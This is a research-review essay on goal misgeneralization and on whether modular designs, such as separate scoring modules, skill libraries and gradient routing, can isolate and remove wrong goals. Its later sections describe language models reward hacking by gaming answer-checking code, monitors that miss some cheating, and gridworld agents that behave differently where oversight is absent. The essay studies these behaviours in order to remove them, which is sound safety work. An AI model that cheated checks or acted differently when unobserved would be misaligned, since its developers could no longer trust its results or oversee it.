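The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure by itself, since even a script that moves blindly to the right collects more than half of them. Armstrong and colleagues also tested ACE, an agent designed to avoid goal misgeneralization, which collected 71.70% of the coins, about 13 percentage points more than their standard agent. They also looked at individual levels, where ACE went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

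The test would need far more training runs than the three to six per design common in this field. If 70% of monolithic agents and 50% of modular agents learned the wrong goal, researchers would need about 93 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Training many agents that see objects is now practical for simple games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run quickly on graphics processors and to be easy to modify, for instance by moving an object or turning a bonus into a penalty. Agents in the rebuilt games found some of the same shortcuts as in the originals, including in Kangaroo. An agent that receives a list of objects can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on a single processor, so 186 such runs would take a little over two days.

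## Does separating an agent's goal from its skills protect the goal?

The object-based agents that played Pong chose their moves in a single stage that combined the goal with the skills for reaching it, so the researchers corrected the agent that followed the enemy's paddle by training a new one. Other modular agents have one part that scores outcomes and other parts that predict, plan or move. If the scoring part contained the whole goal, developers could correct a wrong goal without changing the agent's skills.

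### A world model, a scoring module and a planner

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann illustrate this division in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that has three learned models. One estimates the current state of the environment from what the agent has seen and done. The world model predicts which state will follow an action. The reward model, which serves as the scoring module, predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet uses them to choose an action as follows:

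1. It generates many possible sequences of H actions.
2. The world model predicts the states ŝ₁ to ŝ_H that each sequence would lead to.
3. The scoring module estimates the total reward, r̂(ŝ₁) + r̂(ŝ₂) + … + r̂(ŝ_H).
4. The planner uses these totals to refine the plan.

A developer could test the goal of a CoinRun agent built this way without running the agent. The developer would give the scoring module one picture of a coin in the middle of a level and another of the end wall with no coin, then compare the scores. If the wall scored higher, the developer could retrain or replace the scoring module alone, because what the world model had learned about jumping and monsters would still be true. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues likewise argue that when only one skill or feature changes in a modular network, updating only the affected module should take fewer examples.

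But the scoring module learns from the same levels as the rest of the agent, so dividing the agent does not resolve the ambiguity between coin and wall, though it may make that ambiguity easier to find. It is also unclear which outcomes PlaNet's own scoring module learned to recognize.

### Better planning towards the wrong target

Ngo and colleagues warn that better predictions can help an agent with a biased scoring module reach the wrong target.

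Suppose a CoinRun agent aims for the end of the level, reaches it in 60 of 100 test levels, and dies or gets stuck in the other 40. With a better planner, it reaches the end in 95. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of failure is.

| | Old planner | Better planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the wrong target | 60 levels | 95 levels |
| Dies or gets stuck | 40 levels | 5 levels |
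| Total cost if the wrong target costs 10 and getting stuck costs 1 | 640 | 955 |
| Total cost if the wrong target costs 1 and getting stuck costs 10 | 460 | 145 |

Running past a coin in a video game is harmless, but the argument matters for agents that can do more damage by succeeding at the wrong thing than by failing. The problem would not show up during training, because the coin is at the end of the level there, so the upgrade would appear only as a rise in the success rate from 60% to 95%.

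The same holds for an agent that is only sometimes wrong about its goal. If it aims for the right target with probability g and reaches whatever it aims for with probability c, it succeeds with probability g·c and reaches a wrong target, a competent failure, with probability (1 − g)·c. With g at 70%, raising c from 60% to 95% increases successes from 42% to 66.5% and competent failures from 18% to 28.5%. To keep competent failures at 18%, the developers would also have to raise g to about 81%.

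This thought experiment isn't an argument for monolithic networks, which can also become more skilful at pursuing a wrong goal. The particular risk with a modular agent is that developers can upgrade the planner alone and never look at the scoring module again.

### What a separate correction requires

If developers also corrected the scoring module, the agent that reached the wrong target 95% of the time could reach the right one about as often, without learning any new skills. This is a strong argument for separation, but it depends on several assumptions.

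Before developers can correct the scoring module, they have to notice the fault, which requires situations where the coin and the wall are apart. The corrected module must also receive the information it needs. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask for help when unsure. Methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a new scoring module that received only this state could not reward reaching the coin, and the developers would have to retrain the agent's perception too. A world model that had to predict the whole screen would be more likely to keep track of the coin.

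The reply also assumes that the goal is only in the scoring module. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices. The agent therefore has a world model even if its designers never gave it one. The theorem concerns predictions rather than preferences, but Ngo and colleagues point out that a single network could also represent outcomes and plans implicitly. A part labelled "skills" might therefore have its own goal, such as always heading right when the agent runs.

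### Two parts of one agent with different proxies

Langosco and colleagues found something like this in their CoinRun agents. These agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state and the actor chooses the actions. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. In its simplest form, the signal to the actor is

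A = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

To see what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to use "being at the wall" as its proxy.

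To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent pursuing what its critic rated most highly would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it. The actor's proxy was "move right", which the researchers call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

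They attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. It could arise from the training signal, because almost every step to the right brings the agent closer to the wall and raises the critic's estimate. If the estimate goes from 8.0 to 8.1 and γ is 0.999, the advantage A is about 0.09, so moving right becomes more likely. This happens all along the level, and in training the agent never got beyond the wall, where moving right would no longer have been reinforced.

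Because of this mismatch, inspecting one part of an agent may not reveal the agent's goal. A developer who inspected the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Replacing the critic with a perfect one after training would not change the agent's behavior, because the actor chooses actions without using the critic. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

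The result does not carry over directly to agents like PlaNet, whose planner uses the scoring module before every action. The actor and the critic also shared most of their network, so they were not strictly separate. But many agents learn skills from a scoring module and then act without it, and their skills can retain an old goal.

### Feedback for one decision at a time

Even if developers know which decision is wrong, retraining may disturb the others. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, illustrate this problem using a team in which one person heats the tortillas, one adds the meat and one wraps the burrito. If the meat makes customers ill, only the person who adds it should change what they do.

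Common training methods do not work like this. In policy-gradient methods, including the one used in CoinRun, the action probabilities must add up to 1, so feedback on one action affects the rest. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, takes the first, and gets a bad result. The update changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, although the agent has learned nothing about the other two actions.

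Chang and colleagues prove that no policy-gradient method keeps its feedback signals independent. Some methods that estimate the value of each action do, provided that the agent's path never revisits a state and that the parts estimating different actions have separate parameters. These methods change only the estimate for the chosen action, by comparing it with the reward and the highest estimate at the next step.

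One algorithm that meets both conditions works like an auction. Each action has its own network, which bids for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives any reward plus a slightly discounted share of the highest bid at the next step. This encourages each network to bid what its action is worth.

The researchers compared the auction with PPO, the policy-gradient method used in CoinRun, and with a version of PPO that had a separate network for each action. The tasks were tiny, with two or three decisions and a reward of 1 for success. After an agent had learned a task, the researchers changed the environment so that exactly one decision had to change. In the most favourable case, where the last of three decisions changed, the auction agent adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO. The PPO agent with separate networks unlearned the two decisions that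 were still correct and had to relearn them.

In another test, the agents learned one task, then a second that needed different actions, and then returned to the first. The auction agent and PPO with separate networks both relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO without them. Separate parameters seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting here, while independent feedback mattered more when a single decision had to change.

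None of these tests could reveal a wrong goal. The agents received new rewards in each changed task, so the tests measured how fast they relearned. In CoinRun, the agent gets no further training after the coin is moved. The results are therefore relevant to correcting a wrong goal once developers have found it. Even then, the goal would be hard to isolate, because this kind of modularity separates actions such as "jump" and "right", and a goal such as "go to the wall" affects when the agent uses nearly all of them. The goal would be easier to isolate if developers had trained separate modules for different destinations.

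Independent feedback might also help an agent learn from a few disambiguating examples during training, because correcting one decision would change the others less. Chang and colleagues did not test this.

### Skills that can take any target

Another way to separate goals from skills is to teach an agent skills that work with any target, then specify the target each time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning has long used reusable skills, called options, that an agent can combine in different orders. Robotics now provides the most practical tests, because many robots receive their target as a written instruction.

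Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into movements, usually with one large network trained on demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested in simulation whether such models follow the instruction. The test changed the instruction to name a different object already in the scene, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original action. On a set of object tasks, one model did about as well without an instruction as with one.

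A robot that neatly picks up the soup when asked for the sauce may be reaching for a remembered position instead of pursuing the soup. That would be closer to following a fixed rule than to having a goal, so the error may not be goal misgeneralization, even though it looks like it. The models also did much worse when the researchers moved the target object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models kept making grasping movements after an irrelevant item had replaced the target, and *RageVLA* (2026) concludes that such models have learned to replay trajectories.

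Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a robot controller that receives the target and the skill separately. A pretrained model, frozen during training, compares the object's name with each patch of the image and maps where the object is. The controller adjusts its movements first to this location and then to the name of the skill.

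In one experiment, researchers trained a robot on demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, then asked it to rotate the banana. The object had predicted the skill perfectly in training, just as the wall predicted the coin, so the robot could follow either the instruction or the proxy, which was the object. Three controllers were almost perfect on the original pairs, but only the one with separate inputs reliably transferred skills to the other object.

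This is unusually relevant evidence in favour of separation, although a failed transfer could also mean that a robot fumbled. The separation was not the only reason for the success. The frozen model could already recognise bananas, and the researchers hid one source of visual information about half the time in training because that source encouraged the controller to associate a skill with an object's appearance.

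The controller also didn't have to learn its goal, because the instruction named it. For broader requests, such as clearing a table, a language model produces the list of skills and objects. An error in that list would send a skilled robot after the wrong object. People can at least read the list before the robot acts, and software can reject any skill the robot hasn't learned.

Larger libraries of skills can improve performance considerably. In *Skill2Real* (2026), one part of the system learns individual skills and another combines them into programs. Learning the skills raised average success on seven tasks from 16.6% to 45.6% with one language model and from 19.4% to 49.6% with another. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes robot programs, identifies which step failed and saves the repair for later tasks. When a robot could see a radio but not reach it, the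 record showed that the navigation step was selecting positions too close to a table. The language model changed only the approach, not perception or grasping.

With a library of such repairs, the system succeeded on 31% of unseen long tasks, compared with 4% for earlier methods. With Claude Opus 5.5, it reached 99% on 80 tasks with changed positions or instructions, but it had practised on other examples of these tasks and been told whether it succeeded. The 99% therefore does not show that it would choose the right goal without feedback. The earlier system also had a skill library, but a fixed one, so the comparison measures the benefit of accumulating skills more than the benefit of modularity. In the earlier formula, better skills mainly raise c, the chance that the agent reaches whatever target it has.

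*RageVLA* addresses the proxy by placing every object at a random position and orientation in the training data. This separates what an object is from where it is, much as moving the coin does in CoinRun. The paper also describes a useful check on a modular design. When the researchers gave the trained controller false object positions, its behaviour changed, even in familiar scenes. If changing the target that one module passes to the next doesn't change what the agent does, the goal must be somewhere else.

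### Impossible targets and unintended ones

Some agents propose their own intermediate targets, which another module can check. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) developed an evaluator to reject targets that the agent can't reach.

Their main test is a grid game in which an agent must avoid lava and find both a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. A module called the generator proposes future states to aim for. About 3% of its proposals were states that cannot exist in the game. About another 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. For example, an agent that has picked up the sword can't return to a state without it, because it can't drop anything. One bad target can ruin a plan. If 8% of proposals are impossible and a plan contains three chosen at random, the chance that at least one is impossible is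 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%.

The evaluator learns how many steps the agent needs to get from a state s to a target g. After each step to a new state s′, it updates its estimate:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is set to 0 if the agent has reached the target and to infinity if the game has ended without the agent reaching it. For an impossible target, D is never set to 0, so the estimate keeps growing and the agent learns to reject the target.

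An evaluator trained only on targets the agent had reached in the same game would not learn to recognize impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same game, a quarter from other games on the same map and a quarter from the generator's own proposals.

The researchers trained agents on 50 maps and tested them on new ones, some with more lava, using 20 random seeds. With the evaluator, two quite different planning agents chose impossible targets less often and succeeded more often on new maps. Adding it to DreamerV2, a more complex agent that plays Atari games, brought negligible gains after 100,000 steps. The researchers suspect the training was too short.

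Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that such an evaluator also reduces goal misgeneralization, because it can reject "mis-generalized targets". This holds only for wrong targets that are also impossible. The targets a similar agent might propose in CoinRun illustrate this limit.

| Target | Can the agent reach it? | Do the designers want it? | Would an accurate evaluator accept it? |
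|---|---|---|---|
| A coin on the path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The end of the level | Yes | No | Yes |
| A spot inside solid rock | No | No | No |
| A coin beyond an impassable gap | No | Yes | No |

The target that matters in CoinRun is the end of the level, and the evaluator would accept it. The evaluator could even help the agent get there by preventing wasted effort on impossible targets.

In the keys-and-chests maze, an evaluator could reject the inventory keys that agents sometimes got stuck trying to reach. This might let the agent open the remaining chest, but it would not stop the agent from first collecting all the other keys in the maze, because the agent can reach them.

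Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent with an inaccurate evaluator may judge a reachable target to be impossible and turn to a riskier one. A CoinRun agent that had always found coins by the wall would have little experience of reaching them anywhere else. Its evaluator might therefore reject a coin on a high platform and accept the end of the level as its target.

The evaluator needs no human labels to learn which targets the agent can reach, because the environment shows whether the agent reached its target. But the environment doesn't show whether the designers wanted the agent to reach that target, so a module that rejected unintended targets would still need examples that distinguish them from intended ones.

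## Can training confine an unwanted behaviour to one module and then remove it?

With a few examples that distinguish a wrong target from the intended one, developers can teach a module to reject the wrong target. They can also use those examples to control which part of a network learns the wrong behaviour. If training confined all of a CoinRun agent's wall-seeking to one module, developers could delete that module and keep the rest. Modules rarely specialize this neatly on their own, so the training rule has to make them specialize.

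*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a rule. This rule is the most direct way to enforce modularity through training, and researchers have since tried it on much larger models.

### How gradient routing works

A network learns from an example in two passes. The forward pass computes an output. The backward pass works back through the connections from the error in that output, calculating how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The result, called the gradient, determines how much each parameter changes.

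Gradient routing leaves the forward pass as it is and alters only the backward pass. For each example, developers supply a mask that lets the gradient through some connections and blocks it at others. If G(v) is the gradient at a unit v, then

G(v) = Σ α(v,u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the units u that directly receive v's output, and ∂u/∂v is how strongly u responds to a small change in v. The calculation starts at the error, where G is 1, and moves backwards. α(v,u) is the mask on the connection from v to u, and it can differ between examples. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0 for some example, that example can't change any weights through that connection.

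Suppose the main network contributes 0.3 to an output and a reserved module contributes 0.1, so the output is 0.4 when the correct value is 1. On an ordinary example, training changes both parts to reduce the error of 0.6. On an example that developers route to the reserved module, a mask blocks the update to the main network, so only the reserved module changes. The mask does not affect the output, which is 0.4 before the update in both cases. After training, the developers remove the reserved module.

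### Why a few labels may be enough

If developers could label every example of an unwanted behaviour, they could leave those examples out of training, so routing is more interesting when they can label only some. Cloud and colleagues found that when they routed a limited set of labelled examples to one part of a network, related learning from unlabelled examples tended to collect there too, an effect they call absorption.

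Their explanation is that the labelled examples create useful features in the reserved module. Because the forward pass is unchanged, these features also make the output more accurate on related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. This resembles gradient starvation, except that here the developers want one part of the network to limit what the rest learns.

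The toy network with two separate paths can illustrate the effect. Let q be the reserved module's contribution to an unwanted behaviour and m the main network's. Both start at 0.01, and learning stops when m + q = 1. If developers label a share λ of the examples, the labelled ones update only q and the others update both:

dq/dt = 2·r·q

dm/dt = 2·(1 − λ)·r·m

where r is the remaining error. It follows that m/0.01 = (q/0.01)^(1 − λ). For λ = 1/2, this gives m = 0.1√q, so q ends at about 0.90 and m at about 0.10. Deleting the reserved module then removes 90% of the behaviour.

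But if the two parts never work on the same example, the main network must handle the unlabelled examples alone, so m rises to 1 no matter how few of them there are.

| Share of examples labelled | Removed by ablation if both parts contribute to every output | Removed by ablation if the parts are strictly separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 90% | 98% | 0% |

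The calculation assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples involve the same behaviour. In a real network the two behaviours may only be related, and then absorption depends on how far the learned features generalize.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one of the channels that carry information between its layers. Besides variants of "California", the ten words the model associated most strongly with that channel included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, which the researchers had not routed.

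### Strictly separate experts

An earlier method separates the forward pass as well. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers and product reviews. Each kind of text had its own expert in every layer, and the document's label determined which expert processed it.

With complete labels, removing an expert worked well. Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between at each step, so higher values mean worse predictions. When they switched off the expert for one kind of text, average perplexity on that text rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for models that had never trained on it. They stress that removing an expert does not guarantee complete forgetting, because the experts still share other layers.

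The method failed when labels were incomplete. Cloud and colleagues compared it with gradient routing in a small language model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. Ablating the DEMix expert for forest stories made the model worse at predicting them only when every such story was labelled. The remaining expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on the much larger set of other stories. Gradient routing removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

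So stricter separation isn't always better. Collecting a behaviour in one module requires the modules to work together in the forward pass, so that when one learns the behaviour, the other may not need to.

### Removing knowledge from larger models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much of what a model learns from unlabelled text leaks outside the module meant to contain it. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, routed learning from the labelled Spanish text to a few reserved neurons and one attention head, and then removed these. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Larger models leaked less, though the largest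 was still tiny by current standards.

They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they gave the trained model Spanish text without any masks, the gradients mostly affected the reserved parameters.

The knowledge was hard to restore. After biology was removed this way from a model trained on Wikipedia, restoring it took about 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. Restoring it took only 13 million tokens when a standard method had removed it after training.

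In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to 5 billion parameters. For each of several sensitive subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics, they added a small module to every layer. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the main network. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. When half of the training data had no labels, routing removed knowledge better than filtering did. They leave open what happens when the missing labels aren't random.

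All of this concerns what a model knows, not which goal it pursues.

### Two destinations in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues tested routing on an agent that could reach either a diamond or a ghost in a five-by-five grid. The designers wanted it to reach the diamond, but they could identify its destination only if that square was under "oversight", which was decided at random for each square. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave differently when the designers couldn't identify its destination.

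The agent had two experts and a gate that combined them:

output = g · (diamond expert) + (1 − g) · (ghost expert)

Training then worked as follows:

1. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either destination.
2. If it reached a diamond under oversight, only the diamond expert learned from the episode. If it reached a ghost under oversight, only the ghost expert did.
3. In these labelled episodes, training also pushed the gate towards the matching expert.
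4. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual.
5. After training, the researchers fixed g at 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

The steered agent had some success even when only 1% of destinations were under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods at 30%. One of these methods trained only on episodes with a known outcome and failed to learn the right behaviour when oversight was below 40%. Another gave a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for reaching any other destination. Its agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight but go to other ghosts when they were closer than the diamond.

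The architecture alone did not produce this result. The experts didn't specialize reliably with the gate but no routing. With routing but a gate fixed at one half, they specialized somewhat in early training, but on average the effect faded.

The steered agent still walked into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because removing its tendency to seek ghosts had not made it avoid them. An agent trained with enough labels of the right kind eventually did better, but at 10% oversight it needed three to four times as many training steps to catch up with the routed agent.

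Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities from dispositions. A capability is the processing an agent needs for a behaviour, such as finding a square and the way to it. A disposition is the processing that determines which behaviour the agent chooses. They expect capabilities to be hard to confine, because wanted and unwanted behaviours often share them, and dispositions to be easier. But deleting a disposition can leave the agent in situations that the remaining modules never had to handle. For example, a CoinRun agent without its wall-seeking module might stand still whenever no coin is in view.

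### Cheating in language models

The largest test on behaviour used GRAFT, a version of gradient routing from October 2026. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is a problem of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization.

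Developers often try to stop reward hacking with a monitor that flags suspicious attempts, which then lose reward. But monitors make mistakes, and a penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT uses the monitor only to decide which part of the model learns from an attempt. The researchers froze a pretrained model and added two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to each layer. They planned to keep one and delete the other.

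- Attempts that the monitor didn't flag updated both adapters.
- Flagged attempts kept their reward but updated only the adapter that would be deleted, at double strength. The doubling makes up for the update that the other adapter misses, so that flagging doesn't indirectly discourage the behaviour.
- In a separate set of tasks that did not allow cheating, the model trained with only the kept adapter switched on, so that it would still work after the other was gone.

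In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It also had to return the code that would check its answer, which gave it several ways to cheat. The monitor detected only some of these.

| Model | Attempts with unintended solutions |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a reward penalty | about 26% |
| Same adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
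| GRAFT, before ablation | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 1.6% |

GRAFT also raised the rate of honest solutions by about 16 percentage points over the starting model, as much as the best alternatives did. These figures are averages over eight training runs for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

The comparison model trained without routing had the same two adapters and also had one removed. It solved the puzzles honestly about as often as the routed model but still cheated on more than a fifth of its attempts. Enforced modularity alone therefore reduced cheating much less than controlling what each part learned.

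The advantage over other methods was smaller in some conditions. When only half the problems allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did about as well. It adds an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable, then removes that instruction afterwards.

### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters on six toy tasks, such as sorting numbers or answering simple questions, using flawed rewards that also rewarded habits such as flattery. On average, GRAFT left less of the unwanted behaviour than any other method compared, though it often somewhat reduced performance on the intended task. Without the steps that trained the kept adapter alone, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks.

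To train a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers used recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. They tested the models on 99 new tasks, with a prompt telling the models to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the version without routing cheated on about 80% of tasks and a model trained only on honest recordings cheated on 30%.

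This result is striking, but it may not replicate because the researchers trained only one model with each method. Without the prompt, almost all the methods kept cheating below about 5%, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. A model that won't cheat when told to is also disobeying an instruction, so the test is stronger evidence that routing removed the tendency to cheat than that it produced a better assistant.

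### How routing can fail

Ward and colleagues describe several ways GRAFT can fail. If a model comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. In a harder version of the sorting task, this kept GRAFT from teaching the model to sort, and a reward penalty did slightly better. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, so some useful skills may end up in the one that developers delete. And if the features learned from flagged cheating don't generalize to other kinds of cheating, the model will keep cheating in those ways after ablation. In an addition task, when the researchers swapped which kinds of cheating the monitor could and couldn't recognize, the model cheated about 60% of the time after ablation.

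It is also uncertain how much of GRAFT's success comes from absorption. In the number puzzle, the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during training, probably because the kind the model already used earned the full reward and gave it little reason to discover others. In some of the toy tasks, the model kept using the undetected kinds during training, so something else must have confined them. This may have been absorption, or it may be that a model already likely to cheat learns little from one more example of cheating, so the kept adapter barely changes. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests they did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

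On a different set of programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model cheated 39.6% of the time before ablation and 9.9% after, close to the original model's 11.5%. The deleted adapter had therefore learned a tendency that carried over to new tasks, which is encouraging for removing goals. But GRAFT confines only what a model learns while the adapters are training, so a wrong goal learned earlier would remain.

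### Routing without labels

A smaller experiment in 2026 tried to avoid labelling any of the model's attempts. The researcher took about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions and calculated the average difference in the activity they produced in a language model. The researcher planned to route any attempt whose activity pointed in the direction of that difference.

Using a direction to identify cheating seemed to work at first, but so did using one based on the difference between vampires and werewolves. The examples of cheating had come from another source, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them from the model's own attempts. Once the researcher fixed this problem, none of the directions identified cheating accurately enough.

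The researcher then abandoned routing and used the difference only to set the adapters' starting weights, so that one was initially biased toward cheating and the other toward honest solutions. With both adapters on, the model cheated 52.9% of the time. Deleting the first adapter reduced this to 19.5%, a drop of about 63%. GRAFT with a monitor removed almost all cheating, although the tasks and models were different.

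Even the 63% figure may overstate how well the method works. When the researcher reversed the starting weights, which should have put the cheating in the adapter that was kept, the final model cheated 22% of the time, hardly more than before. The starting weights may therefore have mattered less than deleting half of what the model had learned. In the toy calculation, too, deleting the reserved module removes half of the behaviour when no examples are labelled.

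The method also still needs some labels. Someone has to write examples of cheating in advance, and so has to know what cheating looks like.

### Would routing work on a wrong goal?

In the gridworld and in GRAFT, the reward reinforced the unwanted behaviour, so the reserved module had something to learn. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct, so routing has a different effect.

Suppose developers add some CoinRun levels with the coin away from the wall, flag every run that misses the coin, and route the training updates from those runs to a module they plan to delete. These runs earn no reward, so if the critic had expected about 8, the training signal is about −8, which makes running to the wall less likely. Routing sends this correction to the module developers will delete, so the part they keep learns nothing from the mistake. Ordinary training on the same levels would work better.

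To copy the gridworld more closely, developers would have to reward both destinations on purpose. They could build some levels with only a coin, which would update a coin module, and others with only an end wall, which would update a wall module. Ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end wall, would update both modules. After training, they would delete the wall module. Nobody appears to have tried this in CoinRun.

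Absorption could then help or hurt the developers. In the ordinary levels, either module can learn behaviour that earns the reward. If the coin module learns faster, it will learn most of this behaviour, as the developers want. If the wall module learns faster, the coin module may have little left to learn, and deleting the wall module could remove most of the agent's ability to reach any destination. The coin module might also learn to use the wall, since it too receives the whole image.

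An agent with such a design could still see the walls it has to jump over, which is an advantage over deleting a known proxy from its inputs, as researchers did with the enemy in Pong. But developers who know the proxy and can build levels that separate it from the coin could add those levels to ordinary training instead, as Koch and colleagues did.

Routing would be more clearly useful where developers can recognize the wrong behaviour but can't trust the reward to discourage it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume roughly the opposite. Their method favours training levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so nobody has to identify the proxy in advance. But it needs a reliable reward in the levels that distinguish the two goals, and the reward may well be wrong in such unusual cases. They note that other assumptions may be necessary if no level available before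 deployment distinguishes the goals.

Even with routing, it is still hard to separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall if the coin is at the wall in every training level. A monitor that flags runs to the wall will flag every successful run, and routing them all would put everything the agent learns from success into the module that developers delete. If nobody has noticed the proxy, nothing is flagged, and both modules may learn to use the coin and the wall in much the same way. Deleting either module would then leave the agent with the same mixture of goals.
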